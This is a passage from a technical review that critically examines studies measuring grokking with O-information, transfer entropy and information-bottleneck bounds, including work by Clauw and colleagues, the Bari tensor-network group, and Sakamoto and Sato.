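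Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. The proposed explanation is that the first layer detects simple features, such as edges, that many digits share, while the last layer specializes in particular classes. The result contradicts Liu, Amjad and Geiger, who measured the mutual information of single neurons and concluded that the last layers were redundant.

They then tested whether the synergistic neurons matter. In each layer they retrained the most synergistic group from its initial weights and froze all other neurons. Accuracy fell less than when they chose the neurons at random. Ranking neurons by how much information each one carries about the label did no better than random choice. For networks of this size, this is reasonable evidence that a low Ω identifies useful groups. The comparison with random groups makes the evidence convincing, and the grokking study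 has no such comparison.

### From 250 neurons to two curves

To study grokking, Clauw and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 97. The network has 194 inputs, 97 for each of the two numbers being added, a and b. In each group of 97, only the input for the given number is on. The single hidden layer has 250 neurons with the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. Before the ReLU, each hidden neuron adds one learned number for a, one for b and a constant. An output layer combines the 250 activations into a score for each possible answer.

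The training set contained 40% of the table, about 3,760 of the 9,409 pairs. The optimizer was AdamW, a standard version of gradient descent with weight decay, at a learning rate of 0.03. Each step used the full training set, so one epoch is one step. Each experiment used five networks trained with different random seeds.

Computing Ω for all 250 neurons at once would give a single number, in which synergy and redundancy could cancel. Searching every group of neurons is impossible because there are 2²⁵⁰ of them. Clauw and colleagues therefore reduced the neurons to ten variables with agglomerative clustering, which starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, in this case until ten remained. They don't explain how a cluster becomes one variable. However, they used the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, and its routine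 for grouping features averages them by default, so Ω probably describes cluster averages rather than individual neurons.

Next they used the Gaussian-copula estimator to compute Ω for all 1,013 subsets of two to ten clusters. This estimator uses rank correlations and can miss dependence that leaves every pair uncorrelated, as in the XOR triple. As in 2022, they took the lowest Ω as the synergy and the highest as the redundancy. They also recorded the size of the most synergistic subset.

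Searching over subsets partly solves the problem of synergy and redundancy cancelling in Ω. In the six-bit system of copies and an XOR triple, Ω is 0 for the whole system, but the search finds the XOR triple at −1 bit and the copies at +1 bit. Synergy and redundancy can also rise together, because they usually come from different subsets.

The 1,013 subsets searched include 45 pairs, and Ω is 0 for any pair of variables. The minimum Ω is therefore always at most 0, and the maximum is at least 0. Even a layer in which every larger subset is redundant would have a synergy of 0 by this definition.

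For their plots, Clauw and colleagues reversed the sign of the synergy, so that a higher curve means more synergy, and rescaled both synergy and redundancy to lie between 0 and 1. The plots therefore show when synergy rises, but not whether it is larger than redundancy at a given moment or whether a peak amounts to 0.1 bits or 10. Clauw and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled each run separately or all runs together, which matters when they compare the height of synergy in different networks.

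### Synergy about what?

The 2024 grokking study computes its measure on groups of neurons alone, whereas the 2022 procedure also included the correct label in each group. This difference affects how the study should be interpreted, because its measure does not take the right answer into account.

A network that computes the wrong operation can look just as synergistic as one that computes the right one. If three variables in a hidden layer encode a, b and the correct sum (a + b) mod 97, their Ω is −6.60 bits. If the third variable instead encodes the difference (a − b) mod 97, Ω is still −6.60 bits, for the same reason. Yet the difference gives no information about the sum, because all 97 sums are equally likely for any given difference.

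Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system has synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. Clauw and colleagues use the phrase "emergent phase transition" in their paper's title and treat synergy itself as the sign of emergence. To meet Riedl and Rosas's stricter criterion, they would also have to show that the synergistic information is about the answer. Adding the label to each group of neurons, as in 2022, would have been a step towards this.

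It is also unclear which inputs the neuron vectors cover. Each vector has one entry per sample "in the input data", which could mean the training pairs, the test pairs or the whole table. The 2022 study used test images. During the plateau the network treats training and test pairs very differently, so the choice could change the curves. It also determines whether the measure can be used without a test set.

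### Five phases at low weight decay

Clauw and colleagues give the lower weight decay setting as 0.01 in one passage, but as 0.1 in their plots and everywhere else. The second value is more plausible. In common implementations of AdamW, each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of learning rate and weight decay, in addition to the gradient update. A weight that receives no other updates would halve in about 230 steps at 0.1, but would take about 2,300 steps at 0.01, a large part of the 3,500 that their accuracy plots cover.

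At this setting, the network fits its training data first and generalizes after a delay. Clauw and colleagues divide the run into five phases, each named for what they believe the network is doing at that point.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Most synergistic subset | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | | |
| Emergence | rises fast | falls fast | grows | peak in test loss |
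| Divergence | falls | falls | shrinks | small peak in test loss |
| Delayed emergence | rises fast | rises fast | grows fast | |
| Decoupling | falls | rises | | test accuracy rises |

In the feature learning phase, they suggest, neurons learn basic patterns independently, and many learn similar ones. In the emergence phase, the network begins to combine these features and forms a synergistic sub-network that could generalize. At low weight decay, this first attempt fails. During divergence, the network overfits, in their view because it has too few features to combine and weak weight decay makes the loss landscape difficult. In delayed emergence, it escapes and finds a combination that generalizes. During decoupling, the network drops connections it doesn't need.

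The last phase only broadly resembles the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described. Nanda's group knew the network's circuit, so they could check what it removed, whereas Clauw and colleagues infer compression from a fall in synergy and a rise in redundancy.

Synergy peaks before test accuracy jumps. The jump comes in the decoupling phase, when synergy is falling and redundancy is rising. Riedl and Rosas cite the study as partial support for their conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy, but that shift fits the emergence phase better than the jump.

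Some of the other interpretations have simpler alternatives. Synergy and redundancy fall together during divergence and rise together during delayed emergence. Both changes could reflect the overall strength of dependence among the ten clusters, since weaker dependence would move both extremes of Ω towards 0 and stronger dependence would move them away from it. The total correlation, which measures this strength, would show whether it changed, but Clauw and colleagues do not report it.

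The growth of the most synergistic subset is not independent evidence either, since larger subsets can reach lower values of Ω. This subset should grow as synergy spreads across the layer, so its growth adds little to the evidence from the synergy curve.

They also interpret the peak in test loss during the emergence phase as a sign that the network is moving away from memorization. A more ordinary explanation could be that the network is still memorizing and growing more confident in its wrong answers on test pairs. This would also raise test loss, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

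Clauw and colleagues give no rule for where one phase ends and the next begins. They assigned the phases by looking at the curves, and they don't report how much the boundaries moved between the five seeds. Another team would have to judge its own runs by eye too. Without a rule, the phases also can't be used for forecasting, because the analyst has to see the later phases to know, for example, that the first rise in synergy would fail.

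### Stronger weight decay and larger initial weights

At a weight decay of 2, test accuracy follows training accuracy after a shorter delay and rises more steeply. The divergence and delayed emergence phases do not occur. Instead, feature learning leads to an emergence phase with a higher peak in synergy and a larger synergistic subset, and decoupling begins immediately afterwards. Synergy and redundancy hardly change in the finalizing phase, which comes after test loss has settled.

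This is probably the most informative comparison in the study. If divergence and delayed emergence are part of the plateau, a setting that shortens the plateau should remove them, and it does. Clauw and colleagues offer two possible reasons but test neither. Weight decay may reduce the number of active features and push the network towards shared, more robust ones, or it may smooth the loss landscape so that the optimizer finds good combinations more easily.

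However, weight decay might affect synergy directly, whether or not the network generalizes, because penalizing large weights changes every neuron's activations and hence the correlations between neurons. To address this, Clauw and colleagues trained a network without weight decay. Following *Omnigrok*, they multiplied the initial weights by a factor of α = 8 and kept the overall size of the weights constant during training. They also set the last layer's initial weights to zero, because large values of α can otherwise make training unstable.

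This network, too, went straight into an emergence phase and then generalized after a short delay. At weight decay 2, redundancy fell and synergy rose at about the same time, but with α = 8, redundancy dropped quickly first and synergy rose only later. Clauw and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss landscape, which they didn't measure.

The run shows that synergy can rise before the jump without weight decay. But it is an imperfect control, because holding the size of the weights constant strongly constrains them, and the starting values of the last layer also changed. It would have been useful to include a network with ordinary initial weights, no weight decay and no constraint on weight size.

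The experiments also do not fully support the word "transition" in the paper's title. In physics, a phase transition is a change that becomes sharper as the system grows. Demonstrating one here would require training networks of increasing width and checking whether the rise in synergy becomes steeper, but all the networks in the study have 250 hidden neurons. Clauw and colleagues plan to study wider and deeper networks. Until someone does, "phase transition" is best understood as a description of how abrupt the curves look.

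### An early peak as a predictor

Clauw and colleagues next compared synergy curves between networks that grok and networks that don't. They prevented grokking by raising weight decay to 10 and 50. At weight decays of 0.1 and 2, synergy peaked before the jump, while at 10 and 50 it stayed lower.

They made the same comparison for initialization. With α = 8, synergy peaked and the network grokked. When α was too low (1) or too high, synergy dropped quickly and never recovered. The text gives the high value as 5, but the synergy and accuracy plots are labelled 50. The text also says the additional runs in this comparison had weight decays of 10 and 50, apparently in a sentence copied from the paper's previous paragraph, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the settings.

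The three settings that grok all have an early peak, and the four that don't grok have none. If peaks were unrelated to grokking and exactly three of the seven settings had one, they would match the three that grok by chance one time in 35. That would be moderately strong evidence if a peak had been defined before the results were examined. But Clauw and colleagues don't specify how high a peak must be or when it must occur to count as an early peak, and for weight decay they switch their criterion from the presence of a peak to the level of synergy.

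The failed networks are also a poor comparison group, because those with a weight decay of 10 or 50 may well have failed at something more basic than generalizing. As with Tan and Huang's criterion, the useful comparison is with networks that memorize and never generalize. At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.03, this factor is 0.997 for a weight decay of 0.1 and 0.94 for 2. For 10 it is 0.7, which halves the weights about every two steps. For 50 it is −0.5, so each step reverses the sign of every weight and halves its size.

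A network probably couldn't retain much of what it has learned under such conditions. If it can't fit its training pairs, the training accuracy curve already shows this, so no measure of synergy is needed to detect it. In the text, Clauw and colleagues say only that these networks "do not achieve grokking" and do not discuss whether they memorized.

The abstract claims that the phases can be used to anticipate *when* grokking occurs, but the experiment concerns *whether* it occurs. Predicting the time would require relating the position of the synergy peak to that of the jump, for example by showing that a later peak means a later jump, and the study does not analyze this. Even then, the warning at weight decay 2 would be short, because decoupling immediately follows the peak.

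Clauw and colleagues are cautious about this result. They write that early peaks "might be indicative of grokking" and that confirming the hypothesis will take a wider variety of models and statistical tests. Their conclusion says only that early peaks "could predict grokking", although the list of contributions at the start of the paper omits this qualification.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, used a different measure, the number of hidden neurons that share the same dominant frequency, or its equivalent for other operations. The study covered 180 transformers, with 20 seeds for each of nine tasks, and used 200 untrained networks per task to establish the measure's level without learning. On modular multiplication, the measure often crossed its threshold before the network grokked.

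However, in all 179 runs that grokked, the network also fitted its training data before grokking, on average even earlier than the signal appeared. Anything that changes early in training will precede a late jump such as grokking. Sivasankar concludes that preceding grokking is weak evidence by itself, and found that the time of the signal was only weakly related to the time of grokking (a rank correlation of 0.18). In the first version of the paper, Sivasankar called the signal a causal precursor and the earliest available predictor, but has since withdrawn both claims.

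The same objection applies to the synergy peak. Answering it would require fixing a threshold in advance, measuring synergy in untrained networks, and training many networks near the boundary between grokking and permanent memorization. Reducing the training set is an obvious way to reach that boundary, since the amount of data strongly affects the delay before grokking. One could then check whether synergy distinguishes the networks that will grok from the rest while both groups have perfect training accuracy.

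### Training the synergistic neurons alone

To examine causation, Clauw and colleagues identified the most synergistic sub-network during the emergence phase, trained it with all other neurons set to zero, and tracked its test accuracy. They compared it with the original network and with the inverse sub-network, which contains all the other neurons. They did this for weight decay 2 and for α = 8. For weight decay 0.1, they took the sub-network from the delayed emergence phase.

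At weight decay 2, the synergistic sub-network grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. With α = 8, it took about as long as the full network. At weight decay 0.1, it reached a similar accuracy but improved less suddenly, which Clauw and colleagues interpret as a sign that this network relies less on emergent interactions. The paper's sentence about the inverse sub-network at weight decay 0.1 breaks off before giving the result.

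These results show that the synergistic neurons are enough to learn modular addition, but not that synergy is the reason. If synergy were the reason, the remaining neurons should do clearly worse. Clauw and colleagues concede that in the networks with a direct emergence phase, the contrast between the synergistic sub-network and its inverse "is not that large". Those networks have the highest synergy peaks, so one would expect the largest contrast there. They suspect that the clustering divides the neurons poorly and suggest trying other methods.

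That is possible, but a layer of 250 neurons may also have so much spare capacity that almost any sizeable part of it can learn the task alone. Comparing the synergistic sub-network with random ones of the same size would help decide between these explanations. Clauw and colleagues included random groups in their experiment on digits but not in this one.

The sub-networks being compared may also differ in size, which is a further problem. The search selects clusters, which can contain very different numbers of neurons, so a subset of four clusters might have 20 neurons or 200. Clauw and colleagues don't report how many neurons each sub-network had. They also don't say whether the isolated sub-networks restarted from their initial weights, as in 2022, or continued from the checkpoint at which they were selected. If they continued, the sub-network would have a head start, which could explain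 its faster grokking at weight decay 2.

The abstract attributes grokking to "synergistic interactions between neurons as a whole", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. Near the end of the paper, Clauw and colleagues leave open whether synergy is necessary or sufficient for grokking. They propose testing this by applying dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, to the synergistic sub-networks. That would be a better test because it interferes with synergy while the whole network is learning. If the network still memorized but no longer generalized, the result would support the causal claim. Riedl and Rosas predict this outcome for any training rule that suppresses higher-order dependence.

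### After 2024

The study appeared at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covered research into the algorithms inside trained networks. Submissions were reviewed double-blind but were non-archival, so authors could publish a fuller version elsewhere. This format suits early results, which helps explain the unfinished sentence and the inconsistent settings. A fuller version does not seem to have followed. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists only the workshop papers of 2022 and 2024 under Kenzo Clauw's name.

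As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication, although the experiment takes little compute. The network has one hidden layer, a run takes a few thousand steps, and the search covers about a thousand subsets per checkpoint. Later papers mostly cite the study's measure as one of several progress measures. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) lists it with the Fourier measures of Nanda and colleagues and objects that existing methods don't adequately explain why a well-designed measure captures grokking. That objection seems too harsh for the Fourier measures, which follow from a known mechanism, but it is fair for synergy, because nobody has yet derived from the rotation algorithm what Ω its neurons should have or why that value should peak before the jump.

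The nearest extension uses another measure and another kind of network. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next step of several chaotic systems. It has 500 recurrent neurons with fixed random weights, followed by a narrow trainable layer and a linear readout. They summarize the narrow layer's state at time t by three numbers, V_t, and compute

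$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{i=1}^{500} I(Y_t^i;V_{t+1}),$$

where Y_t^i is the activation of recurrent neuron i. The first term is how well the summary predicts its own next state. The second adds up how well each neuron predicts it alone. A positive Ψ means that the summary has predictive information beyond what the individual neurons have in total.

During training, Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose to its maximum. Rajpal and Goodman identify the fall with memorization and the rise with generalization, and link the turning point to grokking. The final value of Ψ was also associated with better predictions, including on chaotic systems that the network had never seen. But Rajpal and Goodman report that prediction error fell steadily throughout training. This isn't grokking in the sense of Power and colleagues, because there was no plateau followed by a late jump in performance that the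 turning point of Ψ could coincide with.

Ψ can also rise because redundancy falls. If ten neurons each carry the same bit about the next state, the sum counts that bit ten times. With a first term of 1 bit, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. If only five neurons carry the bit later, Ψ rises to −4 even though no synergy has appeared. Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge that Ψ can be negative in large systems and use it for comparisons over time, but those comparisons depend on redundancy as much as on synergy. They also compute all mutual informations as if the variables were Gaussian, so the estimates capture only linear dependence.

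One other paper applies O-information to grokking. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) computes it for the outputs of a three-class classifier. With three variables there is only one Ω to compute, so the analysis needs neither clusters nor a search over subsets.

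## Synergy and redundancy among the class outputs of a tensor network

In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Domenico Pomarico, Roberto Cilli and colleagues in Bari, Italy, report that the scores for the three classes changed from synergistic to redundant when one network began to generalize, but stayed synergistic in a second network that overfitted. Sebastiano Stramaglia co-wrote this study and both studies by Clauw and colleagues, so the two papers that apply O-information to grokking are not fully independent.

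### A classifier built as a chain

The classifier is a matrix product state, a kind of tensor network. Physicists developed tensor networks to describe many interacting quantum particles, but this one runs on an ordinary computer. It has no neurons or hidden layers. It first converts each input feature, such as the brightness x of a pixel, into the pair of numbers (cos x, sin x). With 36 pixels, there are 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) ways to pick one number from each pair. The 36 numbers in each selection are multiplied together, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of all these products. The network's answer is the class whose score has the largest absolute value.

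Storing 69 billion weights per class is impractical, so a matrix product state builds them from a chain of 36 small tensors (tables of numbers with several indices), one for each pixel. Neighbouring tensors share an index. The number of values this index can take, called the bond dimension, limits how complicated the weights can be.

The training algorithm updates two neighbouring tensors at a time. It merges them, adjusts the result to reduce the squared error of the scores, splits it into two tensors again, and moves on to the next pair. When splitting, it keeps only the largest components, up to the bond dimension, and rescales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. A pass along the chain and back to the starting pair is called a sweep and corresponds roughly to an epoch.

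### Entanglement across a cut

Entanglement entropy measures how much the weights on one side of the chain depend on the other side. Suppose we cut the chain between features i and i + 1 and arrange the weights in a matrix, with a row for each selection on the left and a column for each selection on the right. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of terms, each combining one left pattern with one right pattern. The strengths of the terms are λ₁, …, λ_χ, where χ is the bond dimension, and their squares add up to 1. The entropy across the cut is

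$$S(i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{\chi} \lambda_j^2 \log \lambda_j^2.$$

This is Shannon's formula again, now applied to the squared strengths.

For two pixels with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, the score cos x₁ · cos x₂ treats each pixel separately, so it has a single term and an entanglement entropy of 0. The score (cos x₁ · cos x₂ + sin x₁ · sin x₂)/√2 compares the pixels, which requires entanglement. It equals cos(x₁ − x₂)/√2, so it is largest when the two pixels are equally bright, and its two terms of equal strength give an entropy of 1 bit.

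S(i) depends only on the weights, so it can be calculated exactly without any images. Araz and Spannowsky (2021), in *Quantum-inspired event reconstruction with Tensor Networks*, had already used it to interpret what a tensor-network classifier learns when it separates top quarks from background processes in particle physics.

The Bari group started training from random weights. Such weights give a high entropy that grows in proportion to a cut's distance from the nearest end of the chain, until it reaches the limit set by the bond dimension. The entropy later dropped sharply in both of their tasks. This drop alone is weak evidence of generalization, because entropy that starts near its maximum can only change much by falling. *Entanglement and Tensor Networks for Supervised Image Classification*, a conference abstract, also suggests that long-range entanglement may not be essential for classifying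 images.

### One task learned in part, one overfitted

The first task uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The group took 10% of the pictures, split them evenly into training and test sets, and kept three classes (dress, sneaker and bag), which leaves about 900 training images. They shrank each picture to 6 × 6 pixels. A sneaker is still easy to recognize at this size from the first and last rows of pixels.

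In the second task, the network classifies land cover in Apulia, southern Italy, as cropland, olive trees or grapevines. It uses measurements from the PRISMA satellite, which records more than 240 spectral bands, and a feature-selection algorithm picked the 43 most useful bands. The labels come from an Italian agricultural agency.

| | Fashion-MNIST | Land cover |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 36 pixels | 43 spectral bands |
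| Test accuracy by class | sneaker about 90%, dress slightly lower, bag below 10% | grapevine about 50%, olive tree 35%, cropland 28% |
| Ω at the start | strongly negative | strongly negative |
| Change in Ω | sharp, around sweeps 8–9 | more gradual, around sweep 46 |
| Ω afterwards | positive | negative |

If the classes are equally common, the average test accuracy is at most about 63% on Fashion-MNIST and about 38% on land cover, where guessing would give 33%.

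On Fashion-MNIST, Ω peaked just after turning positive and then settled. The change coincided with the drop in entanglement entropy and the rise in test accuracy. The group calls positive Ω among the outputs "a signature of successful learning" and interprets the negative value on land cover as a sign of a random or overfitted classifier.

The paper also reports a small peak in Ω one sweep before the main change and describes it as forecasting that change. But the peak appeared in both tasks, including the one where the network failed to generalize. At best, it predicts that the outputs will reorganize one sweep later, not whether test accuracy will improve much.

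The strongly negative starting values are also harder to explain than the group suggests. The group attributes them to the random weights, but three unrelated scores would have Ω = 0. All three scores may depend on the same two features of an image, so that any two scores could determine the third, as in the XOR triple. The negative values could also come from an error in the nearest-neighbour estimator, which infers entropies from distances between data points.

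### Which samples?

It is unclear what data the group used to compute Ω. They write that the scores "are sampled" at each training step, and their estimator formula defines the number of samples, T, as the total number of training steps. Taken literally, this means they followed the three scores over time, which would give one value of Ω for a whole run. But their plots show Ω changing from sweep to sweep.

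More probably, they ran a set of images through the network at each step and treated each image's three scores as one sample. If so, the definition of T is a mistake carried over from another formula. They don't say how many images they used or whether these were training or test images. As with the hidden neurons in the study by Clauw and colleagues, it is therefore unclear whether someone without a test set could use the measure. The version published in *Technologies* in September 2025 has the same wording.

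The shaded bands around the Ω curves show the spread over the six orders in which the three scores can enter the formula. The true value of Ω is the same for every order, so the bands reflect only inconsistencies in the estimator. They do not help to judge how reliable the values are, because they do not show how much Ω would vary with other images or other random starting weights. The group reports no repeated runs.

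### Redundancy from a missing class

If the samples are images, we can calculate Ω for an ideal classifier. Suppose the three classes are equally common and the network always gives a score of 1 to the correct class and 0 to the other two. The scores for dress and sneaker then have a mutual information of about 0.25 bits. Once the bag score is known, this rises to 0.67 bits. When the bag score is 0, which happens two-thirds of the time, exactly one of the other scores is 1, so either one determines the other. Ω is therefore 0.25 − 0.67, or about −0.42 bits, which means that a perfect three-class classifier is synergistic.

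Now suppose the network only separates sneakers from everything else, and all three scores follow this distinction. The scores are then copies of a single yes-or-no variable with an entropy of 0.92 bits, so confusing two classes has changed Ω from a negative value to +0.92 bits.

The network trained on Fashion-MNIST is closer to the second case, since it recognizes sneakers and dresses but labels fewer than 10% of test bags correctly. Its positive Ω could come partly from its failure on bags. The land-cover network reached about 90% training accuracy on grapevines and almost 80% on olive trees. If the group used training images, one would expect a negative Ω from a network that separates its classes fairly well.

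Unlike the ideal scores in this calculation, real scores vary continuously, so Ω also depends on how they vary within each class, which could change its sign. If the bag score hardly varied, Ω would be close to 0. The ideal cases still show that positive Ω among outputs is not a general indicator of successful classification. A third class that the network can recognize at low resolution would make a better test than bags.

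As in the grokking study by Clauw and colleagues, Ω does not depend on the correct labels, so swapping the outputs for dress and sneaker would not change it.

### Transfer entropy between class components

The group also examined whether learning one class influences the learning of another. They call the weights for one class a mask. For each pixel in each mask, they tracked the magnetization, a number between −1 and 1 that describes which brightness the weights favour, with values near +1 corresponding to dark pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, the sneaker mask developed a clear pattern of magnetization a few sweeps before the dress mask did.

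Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one time series helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past already reveals. If Sₜ is the magnetization of a pixel in the sneaker mask at sweep t and Dₜ that of a pixel in the dress mask, the transfer entropy from S to D is

$$\mathrm{TE}_{S\to D} = I\big(D_{t+1};\,S_t,\dots,S_{t-\tau+1}\,\big|\,D_t,\dots,D_{t-\tau'+1}\big).$$

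The group calls τ the delay, but in this definition it is the number of past sweeps of S the calculation uses. They averaged over all pairs of pixels, 1,296 for each direction on Fashion-MNIST.

For example, let S be a series of coin tosses and let D repeat each toss one sweep later. The transfer entropy is then 1 bit from S to D and 0 from D to S. But the result is the same if S has no effect on D and both repeat the tosses of a hidden coin, with S one sweep ahead. Transfer entropy can therefore show which series leads, but not whether it causes the other to change.

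This limitation matters here because the same training procedure drives all three masks. Each mask also changes substantially only once, so each series contains essentially one event. If sneakers are easier to learn, their mask will change first and help predict the dress mask, whether or not the sneaker mask influences the dress mask.

The estimates may also be wrong because the procedure the group describes conditions on the next value of D instead of on its past. This would measure how closely the two pasts are related once that value is known. The journal version describes the same procedure. If the error is only in the text, the results are unaffected, but if the code does the same, the reported values are not transfer entropies.

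### What the z-scores can support

The Bari group compared the average transfer entropy on Fashion-MNIST with that on land cover for each of the six directions between masks and each delay from 1 to 10. They report the differences as z-scores, based on the means and standard deviations over pairs of features. The z-score from sneaker to dress was 1.515 at a delay of 2 and 1.524 at a delay of 3. The score at a delay of 2 rose to 2.783 when they included only strongly magnetized pixels. They conclude that the sneaker mask has a "statistically significant causal influence" on the dress mask.

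A z-score of 1.5 is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If these were ordinary test statistics, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. The sneaker-to-dress score at a delay of 3 is also the largest of 60, and with that many comparisons, about three should exceed 1.96 by chance. The value of 2.783 would be significant as a single planned test (p about 0.005), but not after a standard correction for 60 comparisons. The group gives no threshold for "strongly magnetized" and reports the restricted result for only this direction and delay.

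The z-scores are better understood as a measure of how little the two tasks overlap than as ordinary test statistics, because the standard deviation describes how much pairs of features differ from one another, not how uncertain the average is. Sneaker to dress stands out somewhat at delays of 2 and 3, but at a delay of 1, four of the six directions have nearly equal scores, between 1.25 and 1.30. At a delay of 10, dress to bag scores higher than sneaker to dress.

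The comparison doesn't match the claim either. Showing that sneakers influence dresses more than the reverse would require comparing the two directions within Fashion-MNIST, or the observed value with values from shuffled series. Instead, the group compared the influence of sneaker on dress with that of olive tree on cropland, two pairs matched only by their class numbers. The z-scores support a weaker conclusion, that the magnetizations in the two networks followed different time courses, which the plots of magnetization already show.

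### Is it grokking?

On Fashion-MNIST, training accuracy rose steadily and levelled off near 70%, with only about 25% on bags. Test accuracy improved within the first ten sweeps. The group does not report a long period in which the network fitted its training data but failed on the test set, so this does not meet the usual definition of grokking. In their discussion, they use the more cautious phrase "grokking-like".

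*A Survey on Grokking* also includes near-zero training loss in its definition of grokking, and this network could not have reached that. The squared weights of all three masks add up to 1, and the score for a class cannot exceed the square root of its mask's share of that total. On Fashion-MNIST, the sneaker mask ended with about 95% of the total. This limits the scores for dress and bag to about 0.22, but the loss is lowest when the correct class has a score of 1. The network can still recognize dresses, because its answer depends only on which score is largest.

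The difference in Ω is also hard to attribute to generalization, because the two networks were trained on different tasks. One network received pictures and the other spectra, and the tasks also differ in the difficulty of their classes and in the number and order of their features. As with the synergy peak, a proper test would compare many runs of a single task.

An earlier study by the group, *Grokking as an entanglement transition in tensor network machine learning* (Pomarico, Monaco and colleagues, 2025), comes close to such a comparison, but for entanglement entropy. It used two-class networks, for which Ω is always 0. With only 60 images per class for training and testing combined, a network trained to tell dresses from sneakers showed a jump in test performance after about 60 sweeps and reached 88% accuracy after 100. This looks more like grokking than the three-class result does.

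Pomarico and colleagues also trained networks on 20 groups of genes to distinguish liver cancer from normal tissue. Entanglement changed sharply in all 20, but the network did sufficiently better than chance on independent data in just under 60% of them. They conclude that grokking implies an entanglement transition but that the reverse isn't true. In a control experiment, they gave the network sneakers as both classes, so it had nothing to distinguish. The magnetizations still changed abruptly, though the two masks became almost identical.

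The earlier study also found that the number of sweeps before the change varied widely with the initial weights and the choice of images. The single runs of the three-class study are therefore hard to interpret, especially the peak one sweep before the jump. In *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks*, a more recent study of brain scans, Pomarico, Magnifico and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on 15 random splits of the data. They say only that the transition in such networks can share "qualitative features" with grokking. Their tasks again had two classes, so nobody has yet measured how much Ω varies between repeated runs of a tensor network.

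## Information about the input in hidden layers, and neural collapse

Unlike O-information among neurons or class scores, the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, takes the input and the correct answer into account. It holds that a good representation keeps the input's information about the label and discards the rest. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (ICLR 2026), argue that this discarding and the generalization jump both happen because the representations of each class contract late in training.

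### Two mutual informations

Let X be the input, Y its label and Z a hidden layer's representation of X. The information bottleneck tracks I(Z;Y), the information that the layer has about the label, and I(Z;X), the information that it has about the input. The best representation minimizes

$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where β sets how much label information is worth relative to compression. Because the network computes Z from X alone, I(Z;X) is at least as large as I(Z;Y). The difference is the superfluous information, I(Z;X|Y), which is what the layer still reveals about the input to someone who already knows the label.

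For example, suppose a layer gives each of the 9,409 pairs in addition modulo 97 its own representation. It then has 13.20 bits of information about the input and 6.60 bits about the sum, so 6.60 bits are superfluous. A layer that represents only the sum has 6.60 bits about the input and 6.60 about the sum, so none are superfluous, and the network can answer perfectly in either case.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks first fit their training data and later compress, with I(Z;X) falling while I(Z;Y) stays high. This pattern resembles grokking, and in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) used numerical experiments to support the hypothesis that the two are the same process. Sakamoto and Sato try to derive the connection mathematically. Since I(Z;X) can be infinite in a deterministic network, they add a little Gaussian noise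 to the representation, in proportion to its overall size.

### Neural collapse

The theoretical values of MIR and HDR assume neural collapse, a state in which each class contracts to a single point (its class mean), the means spread evenly, and the last layer's weight vectors line up with them. Vardan Papyan and colleagues first described neural collapse in 2020, for training data, and included a fourth property, that the network assigns each sample to the class with the nearest mean. Sakamoto and Sato's argument needs only the contraction to class means. If every sample of a class has the same representation, the layer contains no information about the input beyond its class, so there is no superfluous information.

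### What contraction guarantees

Let g(x) be the representation of input x, divided by the greatest length that any representation can have. The division ensures that a network can't appear to contract by shrinking all its representations equally. The population within-class variance of class c is

$$V_c = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert g(X) - m_c\rVert^2 \,\big|\, Y=c\,\big],$$

where m_c is the mean of g(X) over all possible inputs of that class.

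Sakamoto and Sato first use this variance to bound the test error. Let d be the distance from m_c to the boundary between class c and a wrong class k, provided m_c is on the correct side. The probability that the network prefers k for a sample of class c is then at most V_c/(V_c + d²). With d = 0.5, this bound is 50% for a variance of 0.25 but only about 4% for a variance of 0.01. The sum of the bounds for all the wrong classes bounds the total error. With ten classes and equal distances, this sum is below 100% only if V_c is less than d²/8.

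The bound guarantees few errors when the variance is small and the class means are well placed, but a large variance does not imply many errors, since the samples may spread parallel to the boundaries.

A second theorem concerns information. If V is the average of V_c over the classes and σ is the noise level relative to the size of the representation, then, in natural-logarithm units,

$$I(Z;X|Y) \le \frac{V}{2\sigma^2}.$$

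The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance. It also gives a tighter bound, where each direction with variance v contributes at most ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits. For a single direction with v = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the tighter bound is about 5 bits, while the simple one converts to 721 bits. When the variance is well above the noise, reducing it tenfold lowers the tighter bound by only about 1.7 bits per direction. Contraction therefore limits superfluous information, but the information may fall much more slowly than the variance.

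### Training samples and the population

V_c is an average over every input the task could produce, including those the network was not trained on. Researchers usually measure neural collapse on the training samples instead, and the two variances can differ greatly.

In addition modulo 113, each answer has 113 input pairs, and a training set with 30% of the table contains about 34 of them. A network that acts as a lookup table could map those 34 pairs to a single point and scatter the other 79. The training variance would be zero, the population variance would be large, and the network would fail on the test set.

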